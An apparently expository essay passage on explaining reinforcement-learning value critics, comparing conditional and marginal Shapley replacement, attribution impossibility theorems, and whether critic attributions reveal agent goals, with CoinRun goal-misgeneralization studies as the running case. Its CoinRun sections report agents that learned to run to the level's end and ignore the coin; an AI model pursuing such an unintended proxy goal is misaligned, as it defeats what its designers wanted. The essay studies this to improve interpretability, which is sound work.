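If the critic is a simple weighted sum, its final weights depend on its starting weights. The two inputs are always equal, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Starting weights of 2 for the coin and −2 for the wall would end at 3 and −1, while starting weights of zero would end at 1 and 1. The starting weights alone can therefore leave the wall with a negative weight, although training is more complicated in a real network, which also has to learn to detect the coin and the wall.

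### Conditional and marginal replacement

Shapley values depend on how one fills in the hidden features. Conditional replacement, which SVERL uses, averages over visited states that match the known features. Marginal replacement keeps the known features but draws the hidden ones from all visited states, including those that don't match them.

Consider a state with both the coin and the wall. Each critic adds 2 points there and 0.4 on average, so the two features share 1.6 points of credit. Under conditional replacement, either feature implies the other, so whichever comes first raises the prediction from 0.4 to 2 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.8 for both critics.

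Under marginal replacement, knowing the coin's value doesn't change the wall's expected value. For the 3 − 1 critic, the coin adds 3 points and the wall subtracts 0.2 on average, which gives 2.8. The coin raises the prediction by 2.4, from 0.4 to 2.8, and the increase is the same if the wall is revealed first. For any weighted sum, a feature's credit is its weight times its difference from its average, here 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4.

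| Method | Critic | Coin | Wall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 + 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Conditional | 3 − 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Marginal | 1 + 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Marginal | 3 − 1 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |

Marginal replacement can tell the critics apart only because it runs them on states that never occur. For any critic that adds 2 points when both features are present and none when both are absent, the coin's marginal credit is

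$$\phi_{\text{coin}} = 0.8 + 0.4\,\big[V(\text{coin only}) - V(\text{wall only})\big]$$

The 0.8 is the conditional credit. The rest comes entirely from the two kinds of state that the critic never saw in training.

Integrated gradients, the method used in the CoinRun study, behaves like marginal replacement here. With a baseline of zero, it gives the coin 1 and the wall 1 for one critic, and the coin 3 and the wall −1 for the other. If the researchers' guess is right, the odd signs correctly describe what the network computes. A negative credit for the wall would mean that the estimate would rise if the wall disappeared and the coin stayed, not that walls are bad in the game.

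### The argument for marginal replacement

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal replacement by distinguishing features of the world from the inputs to a program. The coin and the wall appear together in the game, but a researcher can feed the network one without the other. Setting some inputs by hand doesn't affect the others, so they should keep their usual joint distribution, as they do under marginal replacement. Conditional replacement instead uses the known inputs as evidence about the others, so a feature can get credit for the effect of another feature correlated with it.

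Conditional replacement can give credit even to a feature that the network ignores. For example, the direction on the road signs can get credit when the critic uses only the distance. In Sundararajan and Najmi's model of diabetes progression, conditional replacement gave credit to the seven of ten features that the model ignored. They warn that someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

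Conditional replacement can also give misleading signs. In another of their examples, the output is 100x + y, and the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output by 1, but it changes y's conditional credit from about +16 to about −8, because y = 0 guarantees x = 1, which is worth 100, while y = 1 leaves x uncertain. Marginal replacement gives y about −0.67 when it is 0 and +0.33 when it is 1, as one would expect. An unexpected sign can therefore come from the network's weights or from a feature's correlation with other features, depending on the method.

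Janzing and colleagues also compared the two methods on linear models, where they defined a feature's correct credit as its weight times the distance of its value from the average. Marginal replacement calculates this same quantity for a linear model, so its credits came much closer to the correct ones than conditional credits did. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional credits depart from that definition, but they don't test whether the definition is right.

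### The argument for conditional replacement

Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional replacement, although they know it can credit a feature the network ignores. They give two reasons, which they set out for policies and extend to value estimates. First, neural networks tend to use every input to some extent, so completely ignored features are rare outside contrived examples. Second, marginal replacement can combine feature values that don't correspond to any valid state, and they argue that changes in the output for such inputs can't be interpreted.

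The point about ignored features doesn't help much, because the critic with weights 3 and −1 uses both features and conditional replacement still gives them equal credit.

The objection to impossible states is much stronger. Suppose a critic adds 10 points for a coin without a wall, because nothing in training corrected this, and 0 for a wall without a coin. The formula above would then give the coin a credit of 4.8 and the wall −3.2, even though the critic's estimates are sensible in every state the agent visits. These impossible inputs would make up much of the calculation, because 80% of the random draws for a hidden wall would leave it out. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge a similar problem with the method they prefer, which replaces hidden features with those of one baseline input. For images, that method is likely to produce unrealistic mixtures of the picture and black pixels.

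Conditional credits are also the same for any two critics that agree in visited states. This is a weakness if the goal is to learn how a network works, but it helps show which features predict high estimates during normal play.

Conditional replacement measures how much knowing a feature helps predict the critic's estimate, while marginal replacement measures how the estimate changes when only that feature's input changes. Marginal replacement is therefore the better choice for finding out what a critic relies on. However, it can produce states unfamiliar to the critic, and its results are only as meaningful as the critic's estimates for those states.

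### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even marginal credits don't determine how a critic will respond to a particular change. The following critics all add 2 points for the coin and wall together and nothing when both are absent:

| Critic | Coin only | Wall only | Marginal credit to each | Fall in estimate if the coin is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to both together | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
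| Adds 1 for each | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Responds fully to either one | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The credits are identical, but removing the coin could have a large effect or none.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, covering methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values with marginal replacement have both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

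The proof relies on the fact that a feature's credit depends on the baseline, which may be far from the state being explained. In an invented example, a critic's estimate depends only on the agent's speed. Half the visited states have a speed of 5 and an estimate of 0.5, and the other half have a speed of 9 and an estimate of 0.3. The average estimate is 0.4, so speed gets a credit of 0.1 when it is 5. Two critics could both give these estimates but differ at speed 6, where one gives 0.6 and the other gives 0.4. Increasing the speed from 5 to 6 would raise the first critic's estimate and lower the second's, but speed gets the same credit in both.

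Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the class of models is rich enough, then for any behaviour near the current input and any amount of credit, some model has both. Any rule that uses only the credit to distinguish two kinds of behaviour therefore does no better than guessing in the worst case. For example, a rule that always correctly classifies critics whose estimates rise with speed will always misclassify some critic whose estimate falls with speed.

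The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes being asked about. The proof also extends to features with a limited set of values, provided there are more than a few.
- The class of models includes every function that behaves as specified near the input and consists of simple linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

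The theorem therefore applies to critics with inputs such as speeds, positions or joint angles. It doesn't apply directly to features that are only present or absent, such as the coin and wall above or the map squares in Crafter, although the last table shows a similar failure for them. It also doesn't cover conditional replacement, which isn't linear in the required sense. Conditional replacement gives the 3 − 1 critic's features 0.8 each instead of 2.4 and −0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional replacement but leave the proof to future work.

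The theorem is about the worst case over all the functions a network could represent, and training might rule out the worst ones. Training wouldn't rule them out in the speed example, because the two critics agree at every speed the agent visits. To test typical cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the credits to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. These networks weren't critics, but there is no evident reason why critics would be easier to explain.

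The credits still correctly divide the difference between an estimate and its baseline, but people often use them to predict what would happen if a feature changed. The gradient can be used to predict the effect of very small changes reliably. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the output. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect sensitivity to ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

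*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different theorem, about retraining the same model. If two features are interchangeable, one trained model may rely more on the first and another on the second. No ranking can then match every model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. The paper recommends averaging importance scores over many retrained models and accepting ties. The averages would show which features critics tend to use after a given kind of training, but they could hide that the critic in use relies almost entirely on one of the two. The paper also wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem proves completeness and linearity can't coexist, when Shapley values with marginal replacement have both.

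### Breaking the tie

The direct way to test what a critic relies on is to show it the states missing from its training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a modified CoinRun that can put the coin anywhere in a level. They trained an agent with the coin always at the end, then compared the critic's average value estimates on 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

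This critic was therefore close to adding 0 for the coin and 2 for the end of the level. Conditional replacement would still divide the credit equally between them, while marginal replacement would give the coin nothing. A gradient map would have been less clear, since the team's maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The game rendered the test images, so they contained no blurs or patches. However, an average over images could hide effects that cancel out between them. The result doesn't show what the critic in the attribution study relied on, because that was a different network trained on a slightly different version of the game.

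A similar test for that network would be to delete the hidden coin feature, as the researchers did with the buzzsaw feature. The estimate should fall by about 1 point for a 1 + 1 critic and about 3 points for a 3 − 1 critic.

Changing the training data can prevent the tie. Suppose 1% of states showed the coin alone, where the correct rise is 2 points, and another 1% showed the wall alone, where it is 0. The 1 + 1 critic and the 3 − 1 critic would each be wrong by 1 point in all of these states. A critic that added 2 for the coin and nothing for the wall would be right everywhere, so training would now favour it.

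Small changes of this kind have improved agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it wherever it was. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. Both studies measured where the agents went, so confirming that their critics had changed too would take another test like the one on 950 images.

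More varied data still leaves a choice between the two kinds of replacement. Suppose 78% of states now show neither feature and 20% still show both, and the critic responds only to the coin. In a state with both, marginal replacement gives the coin 1.58 and the wall 0. Conditional replacement gives the coin 0.84 and the wall 0.74, because a wall still strongly predicts a coin.

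## Does an explanation of the critic explain the agent?

The estimates of one CoinRun critic in the previous section depended on the end of the level and not on the coin. That does not necessarily mean the agent itself was trying to reach the end of the level. Naderi and colleagues infer what an agent is after from what raises the value estimate, and they recommend editing a critic's input as a means of "probing what an agent values about the world". By contrast, Beechey and colleagues argued in 2023 that Shapley values of a value function explain how return is predicted, and have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent".

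A reasonable argument for the first view is that training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic predicted, so the actor should learn to seek states with high estimates. The main objection is that a feature can help predict the return without affecting what the agent does.

### Predicting a return and earning it

The prediction game hides features from someone who is guessing the critic's estimate, while the agent still sees the whole state. Hiding the same features from the agent might change its action and therefore its return, but the prediction game never considers this. In their 2025 extension, Beechey and colleagues define an outcome game that does. The worth of a subset of features C in state s is

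$$w^{\text{out}}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

This is the average return if the agent observes only the features in C whenever it is in state s, and all features in every other state. In state s, the policy μ_C averages the agent's action probabilities over the visited states that match s on the features in C. In other states, μ_C is the agent's normal policy. Shapley values then divide among the features the difference between the return when all of them are observed in s and the return when none are.

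The road signs show how the two games differ. At the second junction, turning left reaches the destination for a return of 9, while turning right takes the vehicle off the map for a return of −1. With the whole sign hidden, the vehicle turns each way half the time, for an average return of 4. Showing either the direction or the distance is enough to restore the return to 9, so each gets half of the 5-point gain. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so hiding the sign does not lower the return.

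| Sign | Credit to each feature for the prediction | Credit to each feature for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | −0.25 | 0 |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 |

Beechey and colleagues' clearest example is tic-tac-toe. The agent plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent, a draw earns 0 and a loss earns −1. In the position they study, the opponent has marked two squares and the agent must block a third or lose. Every game between these players is a draw, so the value is 0 in every position the agent reaches. Knowing a square's contents therefore never changes the prediction, and all nine squares get zero credit. In the outcome game, the opponent's two squares get the most credit, because an agent that couldn't see them might not block. As a simplified illustration, suppose the agent always blocks when it sees both squares and otherwise blocks a quarter of the time. Its average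 return is 0 when it sees both and −0.75 otherwise, so the two squares split the difference equally and get 0.375 each.

The zeros are correct, but they arise partly because the explanation covers the value of only one position. An agent that chooses moves by value has to compare the positions its moves lead to. Here, blocking preserves the draw and any other move loses, so the values differ by 1. That difference depends on the opponent's two squares. To explain a choice, it would be better to divide the difference between two actions' values, as Shi and colleagues do.

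In Mastermind, the clue that follows the guess AA even has opposite signs in the two games. It leaves AB and BA as the possible codes, and gets a large negative credit for the prediction but a large positive credit for the outcome. The agent has three guesses and loses 1 point for each wrong one. A calculation for the case where the clue is the last feature revealed shows why:

- **Prediction:** Without the clue, the remaining codes are AB, BA and BB, all equally likely. The value is −0.5 if the code is AB or BA, because the agent will have to guess between them, and 0 if it is BB, because the clue would identify it. The average is −0.33, and revealing the clue lowers it to −0.5.
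- **Outcome:** Without the clue, the averaged policy guesses BA two thirds of the time and BB one third. BB can't be right here, and guessing it lowers the expected return to −1.5. The average return is therefore −0.83, and revealing the clue raises it to −0.5.

The clue indicates a lower return, but the agent does better when it has the clue. Similarly, in Minesweeper, the number that locates the second mine gets the most credit for the agent's action and its outcome, while the prediction credits are generally positive for opened squares and negative for unopened ones.

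These examples show that credit for a prediction can't be read as credit for an outcome, but not that the two are unrelated. At the second junction, both features get positive credit in both games. In the last state of the Mastermind example, the earlier guess and its clues get high credit for the action, the outcome and the prediction. The 2025 paper makes the more modest claim that the three explanations are complementary.

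### The agent that ran past the coin

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) is an early version of the coin study in the previous section. It also tested the trained agent with the coin moved to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The later version of the paper includes saliency maps of the critic. To make each map, the team took the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, averaged it over the colour channels, divided the map by its largest absolute value and then blurred it. The maps strongly highlighted the end wall in both ordinary and altered levels, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws only occasionally.

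Buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate in these maps, so Koch and colleagues ignore the signs of the attributions and consider only their size. They conclude that the wall appears more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

Another reason for caution about the maps is that each is divided by its own maximum, so brightness cannot be compared between frames. Averaging over colours can also hide an object. For example, a critic that responds to yellow might have derivatives of 0.3 for red, 0.3 for green and −0.6 for blue, which average to zero. Comparing the estimates with and without a coin therefore gives much better evidence that this critic ignored the coin.

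*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post about the first experiments by jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021), also used the hidden-feature tools from *Understanding RL Vision*. The coin had received positive credit in ordinary levels but generally received none in the altered levels. No single feature clearly detected coins any more, though several had coins among their strongest examples, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The post calls these results somewhat inconclusive.

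Jacob Hilton, the lead author of the original attribution study, pointed out in the comments that the team had used the altered levels both to select the feature directions and to compute their attributions. The method keeps only a few directions, so it may have left out a weak coin direction that still received some credit. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and computing their attributions on the altered ones.

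If the coin's credit still fell, it could be because the early layers detect a moved coin less strongly or because the later layers respond less to the same detection. For example, an activation of 2 with an average derivative of 0.1 gives a credit of 0.2, which would fall to 0.1 if either number halved. Hilton expected a mixture of both. The altered levels also came from a newer version of CoinRun without the grey squares that show the agent's speed, so they were less familiar to the published network than the team had realised.

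The team did not reply in the thread. The later paper comes closest to an answer, since its gradient maps and comparison of 950 images don't require anyone to select features. But these tests used the team's own network and measured only its overall response to the coin, so they don't show which part of Hilton's network responded differently.

In the later paper, the team also tested whether the actor and critic had learned the same substitute for the coin. They changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The team concluded that the critic had learned to favour the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

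The estimates would favour staying at the wall even if a high estimate there only predicts that a reward will follow soon, one the agent earned in training by continuing to the right. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 at the wall and 0.6 beyond it, with no reward for passing through. With the discount factor of 0.999, the gap that trains the actor is about −0.001 for staying and −0.30 for passing through, so an agent that chose actions by these estimates would stay. This is strong evidence that what raises a critic's estimate can differ from what the actor pursues, even though the two outputs shared most of their layers. The evidence comes from levels unlike any in training, so the critic and actor may agree much better in familiar ones.

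### When the critic affects behaviour

How much a critic's estimates matter for behaviour depends on how the agent uses them.

During training, the critic's value estimates affect the updates to the actor. Garcin and colleagues found that this influence persists even when the actor and critic have separate networks. Giving the critic an additional training objective often changed the information in the actor's features too. For ordinary PPO, they traced the influence to the data, because the critic's estimates changed the policy, which then visited states containing more information relevant to the critic. The actor's network did not extract a significantly different share of the available value information.

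However, a feature can have a large effect on the estimate and little effect on training, because the actor learns from the difference between successive estimates. If a level's background adds 0.2 to the estimate in every state, it changes each difference by only 0.999 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.0002. An object that adds 0.2 when it comes into view changes the difference at that step by almost 0.2. An attribution for a single state would give both the same credit.

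Some agents, such as deep Q-networks and AlphaZero, also use value estimates when they act. In these agents, a feature can directly change the choice of action if it changes the estimates for some actions more than for others.

In many other agents, the critic has no role after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that most people who train language models with PPO deploy only the policy, and that the value model is often never saved or released. The paper proposes using the value model to guide a search through possible continuations of a text, so its estimates would affect the output. Without such a search, deleting the critic's output layer would not change any action probability. This is why the CoinRun critic's brief hallucinations could leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

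Theoretical work on agency depends on the same distinction. *Discovering Agents* (2022) models the actor and critic as two agents. The actor's objective is to maximise the critic's prediction, and the critic's is to make accurate predictions. The paper warns that treating only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system has no incentive to influence its environment. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, argue that the pair can still count as a single agent that maximises reward if describing it this way successfully predicts its behaviour.

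This supports treating the whole system as goal-directed, but not inferring its goal from the critic alone. In their one-step model, the actor's reward is the critic's prediction for its action, which links the two tightly. A deployed CoinRun actor has no such link to the critic. By the same criterion, the claim that the agent seeks whatever the critic rates highly fails at the permeable wall, because it wrongly predicts that the agent will stay.

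### Evidence that would link an attribution to behaviour

The actor and critic learn from the same rewards, so a match between estimates and behaviour doesn't show that one explains the other. In Crafter, for example, the reward scheme could have led the agent to enter lava and also produced its low estimates beforehand. The effect of the added death penalty doesn't settle this, because the penalty changed the rewards that trained both the actor and the critic.

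A simple first test is to run the actor on the edited states too. In Naderi and colleagues' diamond test, the agent was about to mine a diamond with the action "Do". If removing the iron pickaxe lowered both the value estimate and the probability of "Do", the actor and critic would both depend on the pickaxe in that situation. If only the estimate fell, the edit would explain the critic's prediction but not the actor's choice. The agent should then continue playing from the edited states that are possible in the game, because a small change in one action's probability may not affect which states the agent eventually reaches.

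For an agent that searches, researchers could change the value estimates without changing the network's move probabilities and see whether the agent chooses a different move. As a control, they could make an equally large change unrelated to the feature.

Testing the critic's influence during training takes more work. One could give the actor and critic separate networks, put the coin in random places, and erase it from the critic's input but not the actor's. For a comparison group, one would erase an irrelevant object from the critic's input instead. If the first group of actors pursued the coin less, across several training runs, the critic's response to the coin must have helped teach them to pursue it. If both groups pursued it equally, the rewards alone were probably enough to teach this, and a high attribution to the coin in an ordinary critic would do little to explain why the actor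 seeks it.
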